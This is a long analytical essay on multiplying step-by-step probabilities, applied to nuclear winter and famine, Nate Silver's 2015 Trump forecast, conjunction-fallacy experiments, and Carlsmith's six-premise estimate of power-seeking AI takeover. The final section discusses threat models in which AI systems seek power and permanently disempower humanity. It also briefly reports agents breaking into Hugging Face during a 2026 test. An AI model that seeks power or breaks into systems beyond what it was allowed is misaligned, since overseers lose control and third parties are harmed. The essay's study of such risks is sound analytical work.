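This estimate again uses 100 bombs that each burn 13 km², or 1,300 km² in all, and assumes that all the fuel burns. That leaves three uncertain links. The central case uses the 40 kg of fuel that the National Research Council assumed for cities in 1985, the measured soot from buildings, and the average share from Australia. The high case uses the dense-city fuel load and the 20 g of soot from Toon's group, who also assumed that rain removes only a fifth of the soot on the way up.

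| | Central | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 40 kg | 160 kg |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 7.7 g | 20 g |
| Share that reaches the stratosphere | 28% | 80% |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 0.11 million tonnes | 3.3 million tonnes |

Raising only the fuel multiplies the central result by 4, raising only the soot per kilogram by 2.6, and raising only the share lofted by 2.9. Raising all three multiplies it by 30. If cooling were proportional to soot, at 1.25°C per 5 million tonnes, it would be about 0.03°C in the central case, which is too little to notice, and 0.8°C in the high case, which could seriously damage harvests.

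The three links aren't independent. If they were, the high case would be much less likely than any one of its values, as with exposure factors at a polluted site. But more fuel makes a hotter fire, which lifts more of its smoke, so a large share of the smoke might reach the stratosphere from a city with 160 kg of fuel per square metre. For a thinly built suburb, even 28% is probably too high.

Differences between the 100 cities partly cancel out, but if the 20 g figure for soot is wrong, it is wrong for every city.

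### From cold to hunger

In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) started from assumed amounts of soot and calculated the effect on food supplies. Here are three of their six cases.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Example of a war | Fall in calories from crops | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
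| 5 | 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 7% | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 bombs of 100 kilotons | up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 bombs of 100 kilotons | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

The first two cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the third represents a war between the United States and Russia. The calculation uses the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion.

In these figures, international trade stops completely and people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year. People eat half of the grain that would normally go to livestock. Farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and nobody produces new foods on a large scale. Within each country, as many people as possible receive 1,911 kilocalories a day, just enough to live on, and everyone else receives nothing.

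The end of trade matters most in the smallest case. About a third of the world's crop calories go to animals, so people could in principle make up a 7% loss by eating more of that grain. The 255 million are without food largely because they live in countries that can no longer import it. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues, 2020) modelled the same mass of soot with trade continuing. Reserves and trade made up for most of the loss in the first year, but by the fifth year the world had 13% less maize and wheat.

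The assumptions about trade and farming make the death toll in Xia's study too high if governments cooperate at all. Other assumptions make it too low. The study assumes more efficient food rationing than any government could achieve, and it leaves out fallout, extra ultraviolet light and wartime shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The 5.3 billion is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on deaths after such a war. It is also not a forecast, because the study assumes both the war and the 150 million tonnes of soot.

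Researchers have since looked more closely at adaptation. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Yuning Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that maize production would fall by 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with 150 million. Planting varieties that suit a short, cool season would raise production by about 10% compared with no adaptation, which helps but doesn't come close to replacing the lost harvest. Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine in abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios*, which allowed for trade, rationing and foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed. But several of them work for an organisation that promotes such foods, and nobody has tried to expand production as quickly as they assumed during a world crisis.

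### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' committee judged that scientists understand the climate's response relatively well, and that the weakest links are the choice of targets, the fires, the ecosystems and human behaviour. Many earlier studies assumed larger wars than today's arsenals allow, or assumed that countries would fire all their weapons, when about half is more likely. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll, but it proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads.

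The review's main recommendation is that several teams run their models on the same inputs. Fire researchers would pass lower and upper bounds for the smoke to climate researchers, who would pass bounds for their own results to crop researchers. This should show which link causes a disagreement, as Wagman's team did with fuel. But if each team passes on only its upper bound, the crop researchers will calculate a famine from a stack of extremes. The panel asked for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes when it launched the review, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

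The committee also wrote that uncertainty always grows along the chain, which seems right for moderate amounts of soot but not for very large ones. Once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, more smoke makes less difference, and a harvest that has already fallen by 90% can't fall much further. For a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, a 30% error in the soot estimate matters less than whether countries still ship grain.

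The review has not ended the dispute. Robock and Toon restated their case that same month in a book, *Earth in Flames* (2025).

### Extinction needs more premises

In 1983 Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and colleagues wrote that they could not exclude human extinction after a large nuclear war. They claimed only that extinction was possible, and the famine studies don't establish how probable it is. Even in Xia's worst case, about 1.4 billion people have food. Many live in places such as Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the likely targets and have their cold moderated by the sea. Robock himself has called Sagan's talk of extinction an exaggeration.

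For this famine to cause extinction, food production would also have to fail in those places, for example because refugees overwhelm them or imported fuel and spare parts run out. Fishing, stored food and new crops would have to fail too, and every surviving group would have to be too small to grow again when the sunlight returned. If 99.9% of today's population died, about 8 million people would be left, roughly as many as lived on Earth when farming began.

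A permanent collapse of civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe, and it would require fewer deaths than extinction. But anyone who argues that nuclear winter could cause one has to explain why the survivors would never rebuild, even though most of the soot would be gone within a few decades and they would still have books, tools and seeds. Measurements of fuel, soot and temperature don't bear on whether survivors would rebuild, so anyone who estimates that probability is relying almost entirely on judgement.

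## Six stages to a nomination: how step-by-step estimates go wrong

When nobody can measure how likely each step toward an event is, people often guess a probability for each step and multiply. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, did this in August 2015 to estimate Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Unlike an estimate of the chance of human extinction, his could be compared with the outcome, which was known within a year.

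Silver called his article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages:

1. Free-for-all
2. Heightened scrutiny
3. Iowa and New Hampshire (the first states to vote)
4. Winnowing
5. Delegate accumulation
6. Endgame (a possible fight at the party convention)

Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of getting through each of the six stages. Since 0.5⁶ is 1.6%, he put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. There were 17 main candidates, so the average candidate had a chance of about 6%. Silver gave Trump a third of that, even though Trump was ahead in the polls.

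Silver raised his estimate of Trump's chance of winning the nomination to about 5% in September, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016). In November he still put it well below 20%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Silver's mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, which means listing many stages, giving each too low a conditional probability, and multiplying them into a tiny number. Yudkowsky has a stake in the matter because he has long argued that superintelligence would probably be fatal to humanity, and people also estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of many conditions, as Joseph Carlsmith does with six.

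His main complaint is that Silver didn't condition the later stages on success in the earlier ones. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky co-founded, suggests that Silver judged those stages by picturing Trump as he seemed in August rather than as he would seem after four victories.

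To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each. His chance of passing any single stage, considered alone, is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%, as Silver thought. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate.

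| Stages passed so far | Chance that he is strong | Chance of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 19% | 55% |
| 2 | 33% | 62% |
| 3 | 51% | 71% |
| 4 | 69% | 79% |
| 5 | 82% | 86% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 8%, five times Silver's figure. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 68% chance of passing the other two, not far from what the markets gave Trump. A candidate's strength is a common cause of success at every stage, as a flood was a common cause of failure for the generators at Fukushima.

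Silver certainly knew the probabilities had to be conditional. Arbital's explanation is that people who only imagine a surprising success change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid extreme probabilities. For Trump to have a 75% chance of the nomination in late March, he needed roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the convention. Those figures would have looked reckless in August 2015, especially to readers familiar with research on overconfidence. But if nobody is willing to assign 90% or 99% to a stage when it is warranted, anyone can make an outcome look improbable by adding stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

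The remaining error is treating an optional stage as required. Trump won enough delegates before the convention, so the fight in stage six never took place. If there had been a 70% chance of avoiding that fight and a 50% chance of winning it if it happened, the correct probability for the stage would have been 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%.

### What one wrong forecast can show

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. If a good forecaster gives 100 candidates a 2% chance each, about two of them should win. The victory can still shift our trust between forecasters. If you trusted two people equally, and one said 2% and the other 12%, you should now think the second is six times as likely to have had the better estimate.

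The gap between 25% and 75% in late March is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's victory is, because it concerns one part of Silver's reasoning, but neither is conclusive. The markets could have been wrong, and in August Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might pass four stages, including narrow escapes that would have left him weak. Even if 75% is right, correcting only the last two stages gives 0.5⁴ × 75%, or 4.7%. Silver's original total could still have been right if Trump's chance of passing the first four stages was only about 2% instead of 6%.

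Silver concluded that he had not just been unlucky. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports his admission in May 2016 that his early forecasts were educated guesses made without a statistical model. He also thought that history made Trump an underdog but contained too few comparable races to justify such a low figure. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses a suggestion that Silver should have started at 10–12%. Six equal stages give 11% if each has a probability of 69%. That modest increase from 50% at each stage multiplies the result by about seven.

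It is less clear whether Silver should have known better in August. *Did data journalism lose* (Princeton Election Consortium, 2016), also by Sam Wang, calls the six stages a wrong path, but says only that Trump became recognisable as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016.

Learning too much from one surprise is also risky. Before the 2012 election, Silver criticised experts for dismissing another Republican outsider, Herman Cain, too confidently. Cain dropped out a month later. Silver says he "over-learned" that lesson and was himself overconfident in dismissing Trump. He warned that commentators might overrate the next candidate who resembles Trump.

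### Multiplication is not the mistake

Step-by-step estimates can be right, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the whole style of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and advises people not to use it. The chain rule is exact, and some outcomes really do need many things to go right. A player has to win seven matches in a row to take the singles title at Wimbledon. If we know nothing about the players, each has a 50% chance in every match, so each has a 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128, chance of the title. That is exactly right on average, since 128 players enter and one wins.

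Multiplying probabilities also worked reasonably well for estimating core melts in the *Reactor Safety Study*. The study was most wrong where it treated failures as independent, the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

Multiplying cautious estimates can produce a probability that is far too low. For tomorrow's flight from London to New York to take off, the crew has to turn up, the aircraft has to pass its checks, the fuel has to arrive, and the weather has to be good enough at both ends. Someone who lists ten such conditions and cautiously gives each 90% gets 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, but airlines cancel only one or two flights in a hundred. To get 98% from ten conditions, each has to have a conditional probability of 99.8%, and few people would give the crew or the weather a number that high.

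The flight could crash because an engine fails, birds hit it, ice forms on the wings, or the pilots make a mistake. Someone who lists ten possible causes and gives each a 1% chance gets a crash probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal crash, so the average cause must have a probability below one in ten million. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, in which someone lists many ways for something to happen, gives each too high a probability, and combines them.

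Nobody makes this mistake about airliners, because their safety record is well known, but a new technology has no record to correct it. If someone lists 20 independent routes to extinction, the total risk is 33% if each has a 2% chance and 2% if each has a 0.1% chance. Most people can't intuitively distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.1% chance of something that has never happened, so the total depends mainly on how many routes the author thought of and which small number came to mind.

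Dependence matters here too, but it works the other way. For routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The probability that at least one of several routes leads to disaster is at most the sum of their probabilities (or 1, if the sum is greater). Suppose there are 20 routes, each with a 2% probability. If they are independent, the total is about 33%. If all 20 need the same improbable breakthrough, they mostly succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 2%. Someone who calls the case for disaster "disjunctive" therefore still has to show that the routes are separate and that the probability given to each is reasonable.

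### Seven red marbles

If we don't multiply, we have to judge the whole chain at once, and experiments suggest that people then tend to overestimate its probability. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between bets. One was on a single event, such as drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The other was on a series, such as drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the series, even though its probability is slightly lower, at 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

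They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag in which only 10% are red. That bet wins 52% of the time. People's estimates stayed too close to the probability of one draw, 90% in the first bag and 10% in the second, so they overestimated the conjunction and underestimated the disjunction.

A reader who thinks the conclusion of a seven-step argument is likely because each step is very likely makes the same mistake. In this case, multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects it.

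### Linda the bank teller

People sometimes judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, though it can't be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Rapaport (2007), in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, reproduces a version of the task in which people rank eight statements by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

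Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. But when people compared just these two statements, 85% chose the longer one, as Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller.

Critics blame the wording. Next to the longer statement, "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday English, and the longer statement makes a more plausible story. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in the 1990s that many such errors disappear when the experimenter asks a better question. Collins reviews the claims on both sides in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

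Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of this themselves in a version where each person saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five, so there was no contrast to misread. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that, across 86 people, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The contrast between the statements therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people could still have taken "probable" to mean "plausible".

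Another of their results supports Gigerenzer. They asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Thinking of individual men apparently makes it easier to see that the first group contains the second.

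In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness and colleagues repeated the Linda experiment with small payments for correct answers, and fewer people made the error than in the original. The error rate fell sharply when people could consult each other, and it was lower in groups of three than in pairs. They doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. But their result doesn't settle the argument about wording, because a conversation can clear up a misread question as well as a mistake in logic.

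I would put more weight on neither Linda nor the marbles when judging a chain about catastrophe, because another experiment comes closer.

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. Both groups gave low estimates, but the second group's were significantly higher. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the first group could have read the question as "suspension but no invasion", because it never mentioned an invasion.

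The second group's answer was understandable, because the invasion gave those forecasters a reason for the break in relations that the others may not have thought of. The sensible response to learning of a new way an outcome could happen is to raise the estimate for the outcome by any route, and to keep the estimate for the detailed story below that.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

People also overlook routes that nobody shows them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to say how many delays each cause accounted for. One group of 93 saw six causes and a category for all other problems. Another group of 29 saw a diagram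 without three of those causes.

| Cause | Full diagram | Three causes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | – |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | – |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Mischief | 5% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The students with the shorter diagram should have put 47% under "all other problems", to cover the missing causes as well as the original 8%, but they put 14%. A third group, of 26 students, saw only the other three causes and put 23% in that category when they should have put 61%.

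Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did only a little better. They put 22% under "all other problems" when they should have put 44%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars failed to start less often overall.

Splitting a cause has the opposite effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two separate branches. An author can therefore raise a reader's estimate of a risk by dividing one route into several, without adding any evidence.

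It is less clear why people give the missing causes so little weight. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations: the missing causes don't come to mind, the categories are ambiguous, or people trust the diagram to include everything important. Such trust would be reasonable for a car manual, but less so for a list of the ways a new technology could go wrong or the ways people could stop it.

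### The same six steps as a story and as a list

Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six steps, each with a conditional probability of 90%, so the probability of all six is 53%. An author who tells it as a story, without numbers, encourages readers to judge it as Bar-Hillel's subjects judged the marbles. Each event seems likely and helps to explain the next, so readers may end up closer to 90% than to 53%. The effect should be strongest when the details fit together well and the author doesn't mention where events could have gone differently.

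A sceptic who breaks the same story into six questions can get a very different answer. Readers who are reluctant to go above 70% for anything so strange may give each step 70% and arrive at 0.7⁶, or about 12%. This estimate will be furthest below the truth when there are many steps, the steps share a cause, and most are nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. Listing separate routes to catastrophe has the opposite effect, because each route adds to the total.

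Readers can test their own numbers the way the primaries tested Silver's. Before multiplying, they can imagine that the first four steps have happened, ask what odds they would accept on both remaining steps happening, and compare the answer with the product of their figures for those two steps. If they would bet at 75% but their figures imply 25%, the figures need changing. They can also test a story by estimating the chance that its final event happens by any route. If that is lower than the chance they gave the whole story, they have made the same mistake as the forecasters did about Poland.

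## Carlsmith's six premises: multiplying towards an estimate of AI risk

People have estimated the risk from AI in the same way, though nobody can yet compare their estimates with the outcome, as Silver could with his forecast about Trump. Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while he was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He asks how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems take power from humanity in a way nobody intended and so cause an existential catastrophe. To estimate this, he lists six premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

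The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand fairly accurately what they could gain from having power over people. A system can qualify without being a superintelligence, because it has to excel at only some tasks.

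| By 2070 | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan might do the same work |
| 3. Building APS systems that never seek unintended power is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and tests may reveal the rest |
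| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may warn people in time |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control even after so much damage |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AI systems might turn out well |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

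Each figure is Carlsmith's best guess, so this is not a worst-case chain. As a test, he also tried stacking extremes, and got about 40% with a high estimate for every premise and about 1% with a low one. With six premises, fairly modest differences in each can produce this wide a range. If all six had the same probability, it would be 46% for a product of 1%, 61% for a product of 5%, and 86% for a product of 40%.

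### Carlsmith's doubts about his own figure

Carlsmith warns that his premises are too imprecise for proper forecasting. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He also suspects that detailed pictures of the future like his are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody considered. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and accepts that he may have committed it.

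Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, because the catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous system by accident. A system that lacks one of the APS properties might also seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He adds nothing for people who misuse AI systems that obey them, because he is asking only about systems that escape human control. The bound depends on his probabilities for the premises, so a reader who thinks 40% is too high for permanent disempowerment doesn't have to accept 5% as a minimum.

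A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that an author can lower an estimate by defining the risk narrowly. The lower figure may falsely reassure readers unless they also see an estimate for AI risk as a whole.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small increases would be enough to produce such an estimate. For example, adding 10 percentage points to each of premises 1, 3 and 5, and 5 points to each of premises 2 and 4, would give 10.6%.

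### The first premise in 2026

It now looks much more than 65% likely that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and the premise may already be close to true. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and Carlsmith gives persuasion as an example of a task that brings power. AI systems also carry out long plans. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. AI systems still depend on people in research. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September, but Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

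Setting the first premise to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures raises the product from 5% to 7.9%. But anyone who updates the first premise also has to reconsider the other five, because those figures are conditional on APS systems becoming feasible at some point before 2070, not specifically in the 2020s. Early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control them, and Carlsmith was counting on up to 50 years of progress. It also leaves more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. On the other hand, researchers can now study real systems instead of imagining them.

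### What the superforecasters answered

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own estimates. Twenty-one took part, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table gives the median of the group's latest answers in May 2023, and its last two columns combine the two sets of figures.

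| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 58% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 40% |
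| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 10.3% | 0.1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the others. Multiplying only the first four gives a 14% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster on Carlsmith's figures and 10% on the superforecasters'. They disagree mainly about what happens next. Carlsmith thinks AI systems that had caused such a disaster would have a 40% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, while the superforecasters put the chance at 5%. This fifth premise is a constraint premise, about how well people would respond.

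Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate for that premise with his 95% would still give a product of only 0.5%.

Carlsmith says that the superforecasters' arguments did not move him much. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower figures than his, and he doubts how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to events decades away. Even so, the results made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Discussion doesn't seem to resolve this kind of disagreement easily. In another project, described in FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by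 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. (FRI is the Forecasting Research Institute.)

### Why 0.2%, 1% and 6% can all come from the same group

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked directly for the probability that all six are true, the median answer was 1%. A product of medians need not equal the median of the products, so this gap doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent. The following example shows how the two can differ, using three made-up forecasters and two premises.

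| Forecaster | Premise A | Premise B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Second | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The two medians multiply to 4%, although most of these forecasters put the answer at 18%. The figures differ because neither median reflects the one high estimate in its set, not because anyone multiplied incorrectly.

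Multiplying the medians can also give a higher figure than taking the median of the products. Carlsmith published reviews by twelve people besides the superforecasters, and nine of them gave a figure for every premise. The medians of their figures for each premise multiply to 9.6%, but the median of their nine products is 3.5%.

The superforecasters' 1% may have other explanations. They may have given the premises probabilities that were too low, as the multiple-stage fallacy predicts, or they may have been reluctant to write a number below 1%. The two methods can give different results even for one person. The six figures from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, multiply to 44%, but he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave an overall estimate of 65%.

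The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system with human-level ability across most tasks) causes an existential catastrophe by 2200, if someone develops AGI by 2070. This is 30 times the 0.2% estimate, but it takes AGI as given, covers another 130 years, and doesn't require the six premises. The same group gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, which implies a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200 (40% × 6%). That is easy to reconcile with a risk of 1% by 2070.

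The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% for APS systems. The definitions differ, since a system can count as APS if it excels at only a few tasks, but Carlsmith isn't sure that this explains so large a gap.

### Taking the higher figure every time

Taking the higher figure for each premise gives a product of 10.3%, which is twice Carlsmith's 2021 estimate and about 50 times the superforecasters' product. Someone who wanted an alarming number could use this one and truthfully say that every figure behind it came from a serious source. Taking the lower figure each time gives 0.1%. These mixed products differ by a factor of 100, compared with 25 for the original two, and neither Carlsmith nor the superforecasters hold either mixed view.

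The mixed products are also questionable because each conditional probability depends on what its author meant by the earlier premises. Suppose the superforecasters set a lower bar than Carlsmith for calling safe systems "much harder" to build. Take 100 possible futures in which APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith counts 40 of these as difficult, and by his figures 26% of those (0.65 × 0.40), or 10.4 futures, end in disempowerment. Suppose the superforecasters count the same 40 and another 18 that are only mildly difficult and never end in disempowerment. They would then put difficulty at 58% and disempowerment given difficulty at about 18%, which also gives 10.4 futures. Multiplying the superforecasters' 58% by Carlsmith's 26% gives 15.1 futures, although the two parties agree about what will happen.

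Averaging the totals is a safer way to combine Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' views, because it keeps each set of conditional figures together. Giving equal weight to Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' direct answer of 1% produces an estimate of 3%.

### "Dissolving" the risk

We could use the whole range of figures that people give for each premise instead of choosing one. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by a health economist who writes as Froolow, does this with a survey of 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. Froolow removed the deadline from Carlsmith's premises and asked about the risk if someone develops AGI. The combined answers for the premises multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked respondents for the overall risk directly, the combined answer was 23.2%.

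Froolow then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single low answer is enough to make the product low. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that product, even if it is 100%.

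The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, turn each probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). Then multiply the n odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result G back into a probability:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = G ÷ (1 + G)

A commenter on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* pointed out that the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%. Another commenter showed that 1.6% can't be the overall probability, because the essay gives a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, and those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%.

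Froolow attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to uncertainty about the premises. But if the premises are independent, as the method assumes, uncertainty alone can't lower the average of their product. The 18.7% was higher than 9.7% because the essay also used the geometric mean of the odds to combine the answers for each premise, and this mean exceeds the ordinary average when most answers are high. For example, answers of 50%, 90% and 99% have an ordinary average of 80%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 91%. The choice of average therefore raised the first figure and lowered the second.

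### Two kinds of house

In the discussion, Froolow compared the problem to buying a house in a neighbourhood where a bad electrician called Smith did some of the wiring. A house Smith wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. Suppose Smith wired half the houses and you don't know who wired yours.

Out of 200 houses, 100 have Smith's wiring, of which about 50 burn. Of the other 100, about one burns. That makes 51 fires, so your chance of a fire is 25.5%, the ordinary average of 50% and 1%. The odds of a fire are 1 to 1 for a house that Smith wired and 1 to 99 for any other. Their geometric mean is about 0.1, which gives a probability of 9.1%. An insurer who charged every owner 9.1% of the value of the house would collect enough to replace 18 houses but would have to replace 51.

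Decisions about AI should be based on the ordinary average for the same reason. A government that must choose precautions before it knows whether AI is very dangerous or fairly safe should average the two risks, weighted by how likely each possibility is.

The example also supports Froolow's main point, that no average can replace the full range. No house has a 25.5% risk, so the owner should find out who did the wiring. Someone in a Smith house should replace it at once, while someone in another house can save the money. Similarly, research that showed whether it is easy to contain a misaligned AI system might be worth more than a better estimate of the average risk. But we can't treat the survey results as if they described two kinds of world, because a range of answers shows that people disagree, and some of them may be wrong.

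### What random mixing does to the reviewers' figures

Commenters on the essay argued that the geometric mean of the odds is often a good way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. However, it is very sensitive to extreme answers. When the figures from each of Carlsmith's nine reviewers are multiplied together, the nine results have an ordinary average of 11%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.3%. Most of that gap comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose figures multiply to 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, mainly because he thought it very unlikely that safe systems would be much harder to build, or that AI systems would disempower humanity. Without him, the ordinary average is 13% and the geometric mean gives 5%.

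Another weakness of Froolow's method, which the essay acknowledges, is that it treats the premises as unrelated by picking each answer from a random respondent. But someone pessimistic about building safe systems is probably also pessimistic about stopping dangerous ones, perhaps because they expect AI to be very capable. Applied to the nine reviewers, the method would give an average of 5.6%, half of the 11% we get by keeping each person's answers together. It would combine Kokotajlo's answer on one premise with Thorstad's on another, and so produce many sets of answers that nobody believes. The columns of higher and lower figures have the same fault.

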